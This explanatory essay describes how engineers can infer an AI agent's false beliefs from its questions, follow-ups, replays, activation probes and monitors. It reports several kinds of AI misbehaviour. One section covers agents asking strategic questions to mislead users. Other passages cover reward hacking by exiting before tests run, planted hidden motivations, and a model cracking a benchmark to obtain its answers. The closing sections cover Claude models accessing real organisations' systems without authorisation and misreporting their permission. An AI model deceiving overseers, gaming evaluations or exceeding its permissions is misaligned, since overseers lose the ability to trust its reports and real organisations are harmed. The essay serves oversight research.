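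The simulated shopper assumes that the site picks the pair it expects to be most informative, then looks for the belief under which the pairs shown would be most informative. After five pairs, the shopper had found the false belief and could correct it with an example that contrasted a cheap car with the kind they wanted. When the site was less sure which group of shoppers it was dealing with, the simulation used 20 pairs, which were enough to show that the site was considering both groups but not always enough to recover exactly what it believed.

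No people took part, and the simulated shopper knew exactly how the site chose its questions, so this result is close to a best case. Still, it suggests that an engineer who knows how an agent chooses its questions could learn things from those questions that an ordinary user would miss.

### When a robot names its uncertainty

A robot can spare people this guesswork by saying what it is unsure about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that learns to carry a coffee cup from a person guiding its arm. If the person keeps the cup upright every time but moves it past a laptop at varying distances, the robot can't tell whether the distance doesn't matter or the person wasn't paying attention to it.

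The researchers' model of the demonstrations multiplies how much the person cares about a feature by how carefully they attend to it. When the product is close to zero, it's impossible to tell from the demonstrations alone which factor made it small. Similarly, the engineer can't tell from the server question alone whether the agent has a false belief or a different goal.

Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations and then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop. The person gives new demonstrations with that in mind. In a test, 12 participants each taught a real robot two tasks under each of three conditions: the robot named the feature, showed its current behaviour, or only asked for more demonstrations. The numbers below are changes in how well the robot's choices matched the intended goals, on a scale with a range of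 1.

| What the robot did first | Average change |
|---|---|
| Named the feature | +0.021 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |

The benefit is small and depends partly on how the researchers processed the data. When the robot had named a feature, their program gave extra weight to that feature in the new demonstrations. When they applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

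The participants' reports of what they had focused on are more relevant here. In 9 of 24 tasks, they left out the feature the robot needed help with after watching its behaviour, compared with only one task when the robot named the feature. They had known all four goals from the start, so the difficulty was seeing which one the robot hadn't learned. People may misjudge what a machine has misunderstood even when they can watch it make a mistake, and an engineer who has only one of its questions to go on should expect to misjudge it too.

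### Models that infer a user's mistake

Engineers may want models to help with this kind of inference. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the reverse case, in which a model has to work out what a *user* wrongly believes. In one example, a Python program can't find a package, so the user assumes it's missing and asks the agent to reinstall it. But the package is already installed, and reinstalling it wouldn't help because the program is running in a different Python environment.

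The researchers' formula has the same form as the engineer's. A belief is more probable if it was plausible to begin with, given what the user saw and asked for, and if it explains what the user did next. Their test has 390 cases of false belief from software, education, culture and personal preferences. Each includes a written account of the belief and a record of ten steps in which the user acts on it. Another model marks each answer against a checklist. On a sample of 300 cases, its marks for belief agreed with human experts' about 87% of the time.

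The table gives the share of checklist items about the user's belief that three models got right in two of the subjects.

| Model and subject | Request only | With 5 steps | With 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, software | 66% | 75% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, software | 54% | 73% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, software | 67% | 69% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, education | 43% | 56% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, education | 45% | 54% | 64% |
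| Gemini 3.8 Flash, education | 49% | 51% | 59% |

In software, the models inferred more than half of what they could have found out about the user's mistake from the request alone, and the last five steps added almost nothing. In education, they inferred less from the request but kept improving as they saw more steps. Perhaps this is because people have fewer reasons to reinstall a package than to ask for help with a lesson. The steps around an agent's query may likewise matter most when its task is open-ended.

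These scores probably overstate how well the models would do on real logs, which are messier. A language model wrote the false beliefs and the user's steps, and the researchers kept only cases in which the steps clearly pointed to the belief. An agent's questions may also be harder to interpret than a user's requests, because a user who asks for a package to be reinstalled has more or less stated a diagnosis.

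A model that can infer a user's belief may still not use it. When Ruan and colleagues told models to infer the user's belief first and base their solutions on it, the solutions generally improved. GPT-5.6 Sol's improved by an average of 13 points out of 100. This suggests that the models could have used the information without being told to, but often didn't.

Agents in real use show the same weakness. Software experts read 100 real coding sessions and judged that the user's instructions were incomplete, wrong or both in 47. The agents noticed the problem and acted on it in only nine of those 47 sessions. In 22, they did what the user said. In the other 16, they asked questions but kept the user's mistaken framing. In the missing-package example, such an agent might ask which version to reinstall.

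An engineer who finds that question in a log should therefore consider that the agent may have adopted the user's belief, and give that explanation a high prior if the user mentioned the assumption first.

### Askers who don't ask the best question

All of these calculations depend on a model of the asker, and the usual model is wrong about people. Rothe and colleagues tested it with a version of Battleship that has three rectangular ships hidden on a 36-square grid. Forty people looked at 18 partly uncovered grids and could ask almost any question about each one. The researchers turned 605 of the participants' questions into small programs to calculate each question's expected information gain.

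How often people asked a question correlated only weakly with how much it would tell them (0.16 on average). If they had chosen questions by how much they would learn, the most informative ones should have been the most common. On every grid, most people instead asked questions of middling value. By far the most common kind, with 185 examples, was about how many squares a particular ship covered.

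People struggled to come up with the best questions, but they could recognise good ones. When 45 other people ranked six questions for each grid, their rankings correlated at 0.89 with the questions' expected gain. The questions people asked also suited the particular grid, since their average value fell when the researchers moved them to other grids.

A softmax over every possible question is therefore unrealistic for people. A better model would first estimate which questions are likely to come to mind. As in the lock experiment, then, a single poor question is weak evidence of a false belief. Even a useless question may just be a slip. In the Battleship study, 19 questions (3%) were about something the grid already showed.

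The ranking experiment also shows why goals matter. In the full game, players have to colour in the remaining squares, so some information is more useful to them. For 36 of the 45 people, a measure based on avoiding colouring mistakes predicted their choices better than information gain did. Someone who assumed these people only wanted to learn as much as possible would have misread some of their questions.

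Language models may also depart from the usual assumption that the asker picks the right question. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tested models that had to gather information over several turns. Two fairly small Qwen3 models scored between 0.38 and 0.84 out of 1 for the correctness of their queries, depending on the set-up. Larger models may do better, but an engineer who assumed that either of these two always asked the right question would often mistake a poorly chosen question for evidence of a strange belief.

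Models also ask questions for reasons other than learning. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) sorted models' questions from four collections of conversations. They classed only 17% to 28% as curiosity-oriented, meaning that the questions brought out assumptions, alternatives or gaps in knowledge. The rest were more generic. Agents at work may have more reason to seek information than models in conversation, but if a similar share of an agent's questions are generic, a formula based on information gain will misdescribe most of its questions.

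The value of β can change the result just as much. In the simplified server example with three possible questions, the question about server A raises the probability of a mistaken belief from 10% to 55% when β is 3. When β is 1, the probability rises to only 22%, because a less careful asker would more often ask about A for no good reason. The same question might therefore lead the engineer to investigate if β is 3 but not if β is 1.

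She could measure the likelihoods instead of guessing them. For example, she could give the same model the same task 100 times with a note saying the service is on A and 100 times with a note saying it is on B, then count how often it asks about A's configuration. These counts would reflect the model's habits as well as its reasoning. A more general approach would be to measure β in a game where the gain of each question is known. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) adapts Battleship for language-model agents, with one player asking questions and another, who can see the whole board, answering them. But a model's β in a game may differ from its β when it is restarting a company's servers.

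### Sincere and strategic questions

So far, the engineer has assumed that the agent wants the answer. But people often ask questions for their effect on the listener. "Are you sure you want to delete all of these?" is usually a warning, and an agent might use it the same way. More worryingly, an agent might ask about server A to make its user think it is working there.

Keurulainen and colleagues suggest comparing the two explanations with a Bayes factor. Written with sums over the possible beliefs, it is

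BF = Σ P(*q* | *b*, sincere) × P(*b*) / Σ P(*q* | *b*, strategic) × P(*b*).

The numerator is the probability that an asker who wants information would ask this question, averaged over what that asker might believe. The denominator is the same average for an asker who wants to convey something. The ratio favours the sincere explanation if it is above 1 and the strategic one if it is below 1. Rhetorical questions such as "Is this not how it is?" have a ratio well below 1. Someone who asks one with an obvious answer in mind would learn nothing from the reply, whatever they believe, so the numerator is tiny.

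The probability that a sincere agent would ask the question about server A is the sum of the products in the first server table, 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.12. Suppose that an agent trying to mislead its user about where it was working would ask this question 30% of the time, whatever it believed. The Bayes factor is then 0.12 / 0.3 = 0.4, so the question is two and a half times as likely from a strategic agent as from a sincere one.

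The engineer still has to combine this evidence with her prior. If she thought beforehand that the odds were 99 to 1 in favour of sincerity, they are now about 40 to 1. The probability that the question is strategic is then about 2.5%, so a single odd question shouldn't make her suspect a plot.

Strategy also affects how the agent answers the follow-up question. When the agent said it would restart server A, the probability of a mistaken belief rose to 75% because an agent that was only inspecting A would probably have said B. But an agent that wanted to hide its interest in A might say "A" just as readily as a mistaken one. If the probability of that answer from an inspecting agent is 0.95 instead of 0.05, the two explanations are equally likely again, at 44% each. To tell them apart, the engineer needs evidence that the agent can't easily fake, such as which server it actually restarts.

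The denominator of the Bayes factor is harder to estimate than the numerator, because few people have a collection of agents' strategic questions to count. In Keurulainen and colleagues' model, the strategic asker wants the listener to understand it. A deceptive agent wants the opposite and may ask whatever a sincere agent would ask. If it imitates a sincere agent perfectly, the Bayes factor is 1 and its questions provide no evidence about its intentions.

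Errors in estimating how often a strategic agent would ask each question also build up over a long log. Suppose the engineer reads ten questions, gives each a Bayes factor of 0.4 and multiplies the factors as if the questions were independent. Starting from odds of 99 to 1 in favour of sincerity, she would end up 99% sure that the agent was being strategic. But if a strategic agent would really have asked each question 12% of the time instead of 30%, every factor should have been 1, and the odds should have stayed at 99 to 1 in favour of sincerity.

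## Confirming a suspected false belief by other means

An engineer who suspects a false belief from an agent's question needs more evidence to confirm it. She can ask the agent a follow-up question, predict what it will do next and check the prediction, replay the episode with the suspected fact corrected, or examine the model's internal activity. The first two usually take minutes. A replay requires a saved record of everything the agent saw, and examining internal activity requires access to the model itself, which customers of a commercial AI company rarely have. If the agent could do damage in the meantime, she should pause it first.

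### Follow-up questions

Teachers who suspect a misconception can use a diagnostic item, a multiple-choice question in which each wrong option matches one known misconception. Chin's *Eliciting Students' Ideas and Understanding In Science* gives an example that asks students whether the large bubbles in a boiling jug contain "air", "steam", "heat", or "oxygen or hydrogen". The answer is steam, but many students choose "air" or "oxygen or hydrogen". These two mistakes need different corrections, because a student who chooses "oxygen or hydrogen" may think that boiling splits water into its elements.

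A student with a misconception can also answer correctly, so some items have a second part where students give their reason. In one of Chin's examples, students choose which gas green plants take in when there is no light. The answer is oxygen, because plants respire all the time. A student who wrongly believes that plants respire only in the dark can also choose oxygen.

Similarly, when several diagnoses remain, doctors ask the question or order the test whose result would differ most between them. If a patient may have flu or pneumonia, a temperature reading won't help much because both cause fever, but a chest X-ray might.

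The agent that asked "Which of the two staging databases should I migrate first?" could be counting several things as the second database. "Are there two staging databases?" would get a "yes" whichever it was, so the engineer should ask which ones the agent means. Suppose the only staging database is called "staging-main". She could write this item:

*Which databases does this migration have to move?*

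| Option | What the choice suggests |
|---|---|
| staging-main only | The agent has the facts right, at least now |
| staging-main and staging-old | It takes a retired database, still listed in a configuration file, for a working one |
| staging-main and customer-main | It takes the live database for a test copy |
| staging-main and staging-backup | It counts a backup as a separate database |
| Something else, or not sure | It has a knowledge gap, or a mistake that isn't on the list |

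The second part would ask how the agent knows and offer four answers: the configuration file, the hosting provider's list, the user's request, and "I haven't checked". An agent that chooses "staging-main only" because it thinks it has already moved the other database still has a false belief. The engineer can check the agent's stated source against the log.

The item needs its last option, "something else", because a list of known mistakes is never complete. *Diagnostic assessment*, a guide for science teachers, warns that any class will include students whose unhelpful ideas aren't on any published list. If the agent chooses this option, an open question such as "What makes you say that?" will be more useful than another set of options.

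A follow-up question can also explain why an agent didn't ask something. *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulated a medical case in which agents built on GPT-4o played doctors from different specialties. A child had developed severe obsessive-compulsive disorder soon after an infection. The simulated laboratory released most test results only when a doctor ordered the test, so each order was a query by an agent. The psychiatrist agent never ordered a strep test. When the researchers asked why, it replied that psychiatrists don't do strep tests and that this was a pediatrician's job. Someone who read only the orders might have concluded that the agent had ruled out strep.

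### When asking changes the answer

A follow-up question can suggest the belief it is supposed to detect. Chin advises teachers to ask "What has happened to the water droplets?" instead of "Did the water droplets go into the air?", because the second version supplies an answer. Praise, a raised eyebrow or tone of voice can have the same effect. The staging item has this problem too, because an agent that had never considered customer-main may start to wonder about it after reading the options. The engineer should therefore ask an open question before using the item.

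Moore and colleagues measured how much a question's format can affect the beliefs an agent reports. After each consultation, they privately asked the doctor agents what they believed and kept the answers out of the shared medical record. They ran the same case several times, changing only the question's format. When they asked the pediatrician agent whether an infection had triggered the illness, it was skeptical at the first and third consultations and neutral by the fifteenth. When they asked for its ten most likely diagnoses first, it named a sudden-onset syndrome that infections can trigger by the third consultation, and the specifically strep-related form by the fifteenth. In a third format, the agent gave its top diagnosis and then said whether it believed an infection was responsible. It was skeptical at first but believed this by the fifteenth consultation.

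The medical evidence was the same each time. Moore and colleagues attribute the change to the word "diagnoses", which seemed to make the agent drop its cautious pediatrician role and reason more like a detective. It's hard to say which answer was the agent's "real" belief. A human doctor might also respond differently when asked to list what was possible than when asked for a position, as in the original question.

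An agent may form the belief only when asked about it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises this objection to an experiment by Luo and colleagues, in which a model played a guessing game about a secret concept. The researchers copied the conversation at different points and asked the model in each copy which secret it had chosen. The answer drifted, which they took as a sign that the model's belief was changing. But the model may never have settled on a secret, and each answer may show only what it favoured when asked.

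The same could happen with the staging query. If the engineer asks which two databases the agent meant, it may search its notes for a second database and find staging-old, although it had no particular one in mind when it asked its original question. She can reduce these risks by questioning copies of the agent, made from its record up to that question, instead of the agent itself. She might ask ten copies, listing the options in a different order each time. If nine choose customer-main, they probably got it from something in the record. If the choices are scattered, the agent may have had no particular second database in mind.

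### Predicting the next step

The engineer can also test her suspicion without asking the agent anything. She writes down what it will do next if it has the false belief and what it will do if it doesn't, then lets a copy continue in a test environment. An agent that believes customer-main is a test database should include it in the migration plan. One that only used a stock phrase should list the databases, find a test database and move it. She needs to write the predictions first because almost any action can look like confirmation afterwards.

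Every explanation predicts that the agent will migrate staging-main at some point, so seeing it do so doesn't help her choose between them.

Chin describes a classroom exercise called predict-observe-explain that could also work with agents. Students predict a result, observe what happens, and then explain any difference. In one version, they predicted whether a sealed jar containing a piece of liver would weigh less, the same or more after two weeks of rotting. The most common prediction was that it would weigh less, because some of the liver would disappear. This answer revealed a misconception, even though the students had already learned that mass is conserved.

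An engineer could ask a copy of the agent how many databases it expects to find, have it run the command that lists them, and then ask it to explain the result. If the agent expected two and the command lists only one, it might write "I miscounted", which drops the belief, at least in its answer, or "the second must be offline", which keeps the belief by adding an assumption.

Chin warns that students who always get surprising demonstrations may start to predict surprises instead of giving their real opinion. An agent could learn the same habit if engineers asked for predictions only when something was wrong, so they would be wise to include some ordinary cases.

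Predictions can also be about a belief's distant consequences. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents claiming that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then tested for this belief without asking about it, using tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating how much bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. The maintenance estimate depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

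In the staging case, the engineer might ask the agent how much disk space the new server needs. If staging-main takes up 40 gigabytes and the agent says 80, it may be counting a second database. It may also be leaving room for growth, so she should check how it reached the number.

### Replaying the episode with the fact corrected

In a replay, the engineer changes the suspected source of the mistake and runs the agent again from an earlier point. If the question about two databases disappears, what she changed probably helped cause it.

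Moore and colleagues built their system for this kind of experiment. Researchers can pause a case at the end of each consultation, question the agents, add or remove evidence, and continue. The system also saves every reply, so replaying a case without changes produces the same conversation. In one experiment, the team gave all the agents a bulletin saying that the American Academy of Pediatrics had made this kind of illness a research focus. The pediatrician agent had been skeptical at the third consultation and neutral at the fifteenth, but with the bulletin it was neutral at the third and a believer by the fifteenth. Every agent except the neurologist changed its position.

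The researchers added a piece of evidence and recorded what the agents said they believed. An engineer would do something slightly different by correcting a fact and watching what the agent asks. Several changes made separately can show where the mistake came from:

| Change before the replay | Agent misread the configuration file | Agent copied the user's "our staging databases" | Agent used a stock phrase |
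|---|---|---|---|
| Remove staging-old from the file | Question disappears | Question remains | Question remains |
| Change "databases" to "database" in the user's request | Question remains | Question disappears | Question remains |
| Change an unrelated line in the file | Question remains | Question remains | Question remains |

The unrelated change is a control, because any edit could alter what the agent does. The engineer should also try both corrections together. If the file and the user's wording were each enough to produce the mistake, the agent would still ask the question after either correction alone and would stop only after both.

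One replay of each kind isn't enough, since a language model's output is usually partly random. Suppose the agent mentions two databases in 16 of 20 unchanged replays. If that drops to one of 20 after she corrects the file, the file is almost certainly part of the cause. A drop to 12 could easily be chance.

If the question remains, the agent may have ignored the correction. Moore and colleagues had little success changing some of their agents' assumptions with documents and prompts until they added a simulated article from the American Academy of Pediatrics. The agents apparently considered the source as well as the content. Early notes in the medical record also kept influencing later doctors, even when newer evidence contradicted them, and hiding those notes reduced the effect. It's therefore better to correct the original file than to add a comment at the end of a long log. When that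 isn't possible, the correction should come from a source the agent has reason to trust, such as the hosting provider's list.

Even a clear result shows only that the changed information led to the question, not that the agent believed it.

### Reading the model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, it represents each piece of it as long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a particular piece of information from them. To make a probe for truth, they give the model many statements that they know to be true or false and record the activations. They then fit a formula such as

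P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *x* + *b*))).

Here *x* is the list of activations for a statement, and *w* gives each number in the list a weight. Training adjusts *w* and the constant *b* until true statements get values near 1 and false ones get values near 0. Researchers then apply the formula to statements that were not in the training data.

Slocum and colleagues trained a probe of this kind on the activations from one layer of a model, using 200 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. After checking that it also worked on other collections of simple statements, they used it on facts they had planted in the model. They counted a planted belief as present only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false.

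A positive result shows that the model represents the planted statement more like a known truth than a known falsehood. This evidence doesn't depend on the model's account of what it believes, which is useful if the model might be hiding something. But it doesn't show that the model uses the information when it decides what to do.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, by the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, raises two objections to early truth probes. First, the probes failed in tests on simple variations, such as statements containing "not", which a truth detector should handle. Second, the true and false statements used to train a probe rarely differ only in truth. If the true statements are also the ones that most people accept, the probe may learn to detect popular opinions, and its high accuracy on similar statements won't reveal this.

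Slocum and colleagues' results support the second objection. The researchers planted some false claims by training and others by putting them in the prompt, and their probe classified both kinds as true in most subjects. But the prompted models often gave up the false claim when someone challenged it, while the trained ones usually kept it. The probe may therefore have detected something closer to what a model treats as true in the current conversation than to a lasting belief.

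They also ran a stricter test on a smaller model, in which they planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones and added 20 true facts they hadn't planted. They trained each probe to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of the 60 subjects, then tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the planted falsehoods as false, but missed all the invented events dated after the model's training data ended and three of five plausible but false events from before then.

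This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the facts the probes caught. The researchers examined one probe and found that it responded partly to how ordinary a statement seemed. The documents they used to plant false facts contained more words expressing surprise than normal web pages do, so the probe may have detected a side effect of the training.

A probe trained on encyclopedia facts may be unreliable on facts about one company, such as how many staging databases it has. An engineer should first test the probe on local statements she knows to be true or false, such as statements about which operating system each server runs. If the probe can't distinguish the true statements from the false ones, its result for "there are two staging databases" is uninformative.

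### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Newer tools try to describe activations in ordinary words, so an investigator doesn't have to know what to look for. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains one such method. One copy of a model turns an activation into a written description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. The idea is that if the second copy can rebuild the activation, the description must contain much of the information in it.

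The company used the method to look for evaluation awareness, a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. In a test of whether Claude does destructive things while writing code, descriptions of its activations showed signs of this belief 16% of the time, though Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and under 1% in conversations with real users who had agreed to share their data. The difference suggests that the method detects something real, but nobody knows how often Claude actually thought it was being tested, so these figures don't show how accurate the method is.

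In another test, one with a known answer, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden motivation that made it do odd things, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An automated auditor then tried to find the motivation without seeing the training data. Even with the new tool, it succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without it.

The descriptions can be wrong. Some mention details that don't appear in the conversation, such as a white jacket. An investigator can catch that kind of error by checking the text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to check. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training never directly rewards descriptions for being faithful, so they confirmed their main findings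 with other methods. Researchers at the company look for themes that recur across many descriptions rather than relying on a single one.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because it writes hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation. It is impractical for every step of a long log but feasible for a single suspicious question. An engineer with access to the model could examine the activations around "two staging databases" and see whether the descriptions mention a live database, an old configuration file or nothing relevant. Tools that need less computation read out individual concepts instead of writing sentences. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of one such tool that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they present it as an early result.

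Lindsey (2026), in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's activations directly, partly out of concern that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. A false belief that would have appeared in an older agent's notes may therefore not appear in a newer one's. Questions should be less affected, since an agent still has to ask when it needs an answer from someone.

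### Whether models have beliefs

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that researchers have to study a language model to find out whether it has beliefs, and can't settle the matter from how it was made. They are responding to some critics who say language models can't have beliefs because their training only teaches them to predict text. Evolution selected animals only for surviving and reproducing, but keeping track of the facts often helps animals survive, and it might help models predict text too.

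*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* proposes four conditions for calling a representation inside a model a belief. The representation should be mostly accurate. It should be coherent, so that the model doesn't represent both a claim and its opposite as true. It should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it in deciding what to output. Probes usually measure accuracy, while predictions and replays are better evidence of use.

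A model can rely on a false claim in one task and reject it in another. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on the false claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the mistake when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, so it is unclear whether the model believed it. People can be inconsistent in this way too, for example when they know a clock is ten minutes fast and still hurry when they look at it.

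An engineer doesn't need to settle what the agent really believes, but she should describe exactly what she found. "The agent plans its migration as if there were two databases, but says there is one when we ask it to count" is more useful than "the agent believes there are two databases". From the first description, a colleague can see that a correct answer from the agent isn't enough, because its plan still needs to change.

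### How deeply planted beliefs take hold

These checks help with individual cases, but they don't show how often someone who infers false beliefs from an agent's questions will be right. To measure that, researchers need agents whose false beliefs they know in advance, and they can create such agents by planting the beliefs.

Slocum and colleagues found that the most effective method was to train a model on invented documents. They start with a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true. A language model then writes and revises thousands of news articles, textbook pages, academic papers and other texts set in that world. The researchers train the target model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a special label at the start of each document, the trained model brings up the false claim in unrelated conversations.

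The researchers planted 24 false facts this way, one at a time. The results depended strongly on how plausible the fact was. Models usually acted on plausible facts in practical tasks and when reasoning about distant consequences. They mostly kept believing these facts even when the researchers warned that their training had included something false, or when another model argued against the facts for four turns. Letting the models reason for longer, up to about 1,200 words or word fragments, made almost no difference. Blatantly false claims, such as the one about gravity, were easier to dislodge.

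Later work found a limit that these tests would miss. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to plant the belief that reward hacking is acceptable. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in a task to get a high score, for example by making a program exit before the tests run. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in other ways too, but mostly don't if they are told during that training that reward hacking is acceptable. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether a planted belief would give the same protection.

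Researchers trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favourably, defended this view in debates and approved of its own hacks, so it would have passed any question-and-answer test for the belief. But when it learned to reward hack, it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. Misalignment scores, averaged over ten measures, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four training runs with planted beliefs and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five runs without them. A gap this consistent would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

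Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents failed because they had to override a connection the model had already learned between reward hacking and bad behaviour. When they instead planted a new connection, between reward hacking and particular ethical views, the later training did produce models with those views. They tested only one model, and the belief that failed was a value judgement, not a simple fact. Still, it would be better to test question-reading with new, local facts that don't contradict what the model already knows.

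### Testing whether question-reading works

Facts about an invented company are well suited to this. Researchers could write thousands of onboarding guides, incident reports and migration plans for a shipping firm with two staging databases, and train a model on them. They would then run the model as an agent in a simulated version of the firm that has only one staging database.

An unaltered model would do the same tasks for comparison. A third model, trained on similar documents that give the correct number, would improve the comparison. Training on documents about databases might make a model ask more about databases, whether or not the documents are accurate, and raters could mistake the extra questions for evidence of a false belief. If the unaltered model and the third model ask similar questions, the training probably hasn't distorted the result.

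Raters would see the questions, with just enough of the surrounding log to understand them, but wouldn't know which model had asked. For each run, they would choose one of ten possible false beliefs or "none". They should get credit only for choosing the planted belief, because a general "something is wrong here" might refer to some other mistaken belief the agent has. Two raters should judge every run separately, to show whether engineers often disagree, as the pathologists in Nijmegen did before discussing their verdicts.

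The main results would be two rates:

hit rate = runs with the planted belief in which raters identify it / all runs with the planted belief

false-alarm rate = runs without the planted belief in which raters report it / all runs without it.

Runs in which the agent never asks a relevant question should count in both rates. Leaving them out would make the method look better than it is, because the method can't find a false belief that never affects a question.

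Suppose raters report the false belief in 135 of 300 runs where the agent holds it (a 45% hit rate) and in 15 of 300 runs where it doesn't (a 5% false-alarm rate). A report is then nine times as likely when the agent holds the belief. An engineer who thought there was a 10% chance of this belief should raise it to 50% after a report. If the raters report nothing, she should lower it only to about 6%, because they miss more than half of the cases.

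The 300 runs should cover many beliefs, since any single belief might be very easy or very hard to notice in questions. Thirty beliefs with ten runs each would be much more informative than one belief with 300 runs. Training a separate model for every belief takes time and money. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a cheaper approach, in which researchers train one model on documents about many facts, and each document starts with its fact in a labelled slot. They can then put a new false fact in that slot, and the model tends to treat it as true. On some tests, though not all, this works nearly as well as training a model for each fact.

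The researchers should also confirm that the model holds each planted belief, using practical tasks as well as direct questions, because a model that is only pretending to believe a false fact can answer direct questions much as a believer would. Even a successful test would mainly apply to planted beliefs. An agent that miscounts databases because it misread a file may ask different questions from one that learned the wrong number from thousands of documents, so researchers would need to put some errors in files and user requests too.

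Nobody seems to have published this test. Slocum and colleagues judged models by their answers, actions and activations, and Jose and Stastny by their answers and later behaviour, but neither team studied the questions the models asked. The closest work is probably the test by Ruan and colleagues, but there a simulated user held the mistaken belief, not an agent asking questions.

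## Monitoring agents' queries automatically

A company running thousands of agents can't have engineers read every query, so it would need a monitor, an automated system that reads agents' records and raises alerts. Developers already monitor their agents, but nobody seems to have described a monitor that checks the assumptions behind a query. Two cases from 2026 suggest what such a check might catch.

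### Searches that showed a growing suspicion

BrowseComp tests how well AI models find obscure information on the web. When Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the test's 1,266 questions, the model sometimes worked out that it was being tested. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that after hundreds of failed searches, the model began to examine the question itself, which seemed too specific to be natural. It wrote that the question might come from GAIA, another test for AI agents, or might have no answer and be meant to test whether an AI would admit defeat.

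According to Anthropic's account, the model's searches changed too, as it added "puzzle question", then "trivia question", and finally "AI benchmark question". Someone who had only the search log could have seen the suspicion grow. The first phrase suggests the model thought somebody had made the question up, and the last suggests it thought it was being tested. Any one of these phrases might have been a guess, but together they are better evidence because each is more specific than the one before.

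The suspicion was correct, so a monitor that looked only for false assumptions would have raised no alert. Developers still want to know about evaluation awareness, because a model that believes it is being tested may behave differently than it would with real users. Here, it led the model away from the task. The model identified the test and obtained the answers in two cases, and tried and failed in 16 others. In four cases, it searched for the test instead of the answer. A monitor therefore needs a short list of beliefs to report even when they are true, including the model's belief that it is being tested.

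Such cases are easy to miss. They made up only 0.87% of tasks when several agents worked together and 0.24% when one worked alone. Anthropic revised the model's system card, the document that describes its abilities and risks, to lower the published scores slightly after an improved detection system found three unintended solutions by single agents that the original system had missed.

### What four models took their targets to be

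The other case comes from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Three Claude models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers, but they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems instead. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, when a mistake in the set-up had left the internet open, so Anthropic had in effect given them a false belief by accident. A later search found a fourth incident, from January.

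In July, Anthropic said the incidents happened because the models wrongly believed that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. The investigators read the models' written reasoning, asked copies of the models follow-up questions, and replayed parts of the runs with the evidence changed. They studied the fourth incident less closely.

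| Model | What it wrote about the systems it reached | What questions and replays added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were simulated | It carried on when shown stronger signs that they were real, and mostly stopped when told so outright |
| Internal research model | They were part of a simulated internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped | It rarely stopped when researchers replayed that moment |
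| Claude Opus 4.7 | They were real but part of the exercise | It admitted it had no permission when asked who had given it |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | They were part of the exercise | It always said it had permission |

Mythos 5 is the hardest to interpret. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the results of its tool calls, one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. So it was able to recognise signs that a system was real, but didn't do so during the run.

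The agent's answers also changed over the run. Copies questioned shortly after it committed to its harmful plan acknowledged possible real-world effects up to 88% of the time, but copies questioned by the time it carried out the plan hardly ever did. Copies were also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't see (27% of the time, compared with 13%). Because the answers varied with who was supposed to see them, we have reason to doubt at least one of them.

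In the replays, the model's statements could change without its actions changing. At one point, stronger evidence that the systems were real raised the share of replays in which the model said they might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still took the harmful step in about 45% of replays, the same as before. It may have believed the systems were simulated, or it may not have cared much whether they were. Readings of its internal activity weakly suggested unspoken doubts, but Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about how to interpret such evidence.

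The research model made more effort to find out whether the internet was real. It ran tests and wrongly concluded that it was looking at a complete replica. Much later it recognised a company's name and stopped, which looked like good judgement in July. But when researchers replayed the run from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When they replaced the name with a fictitious one, it never backed off, so the evidence that the company was real made a difference but was usually not enough.

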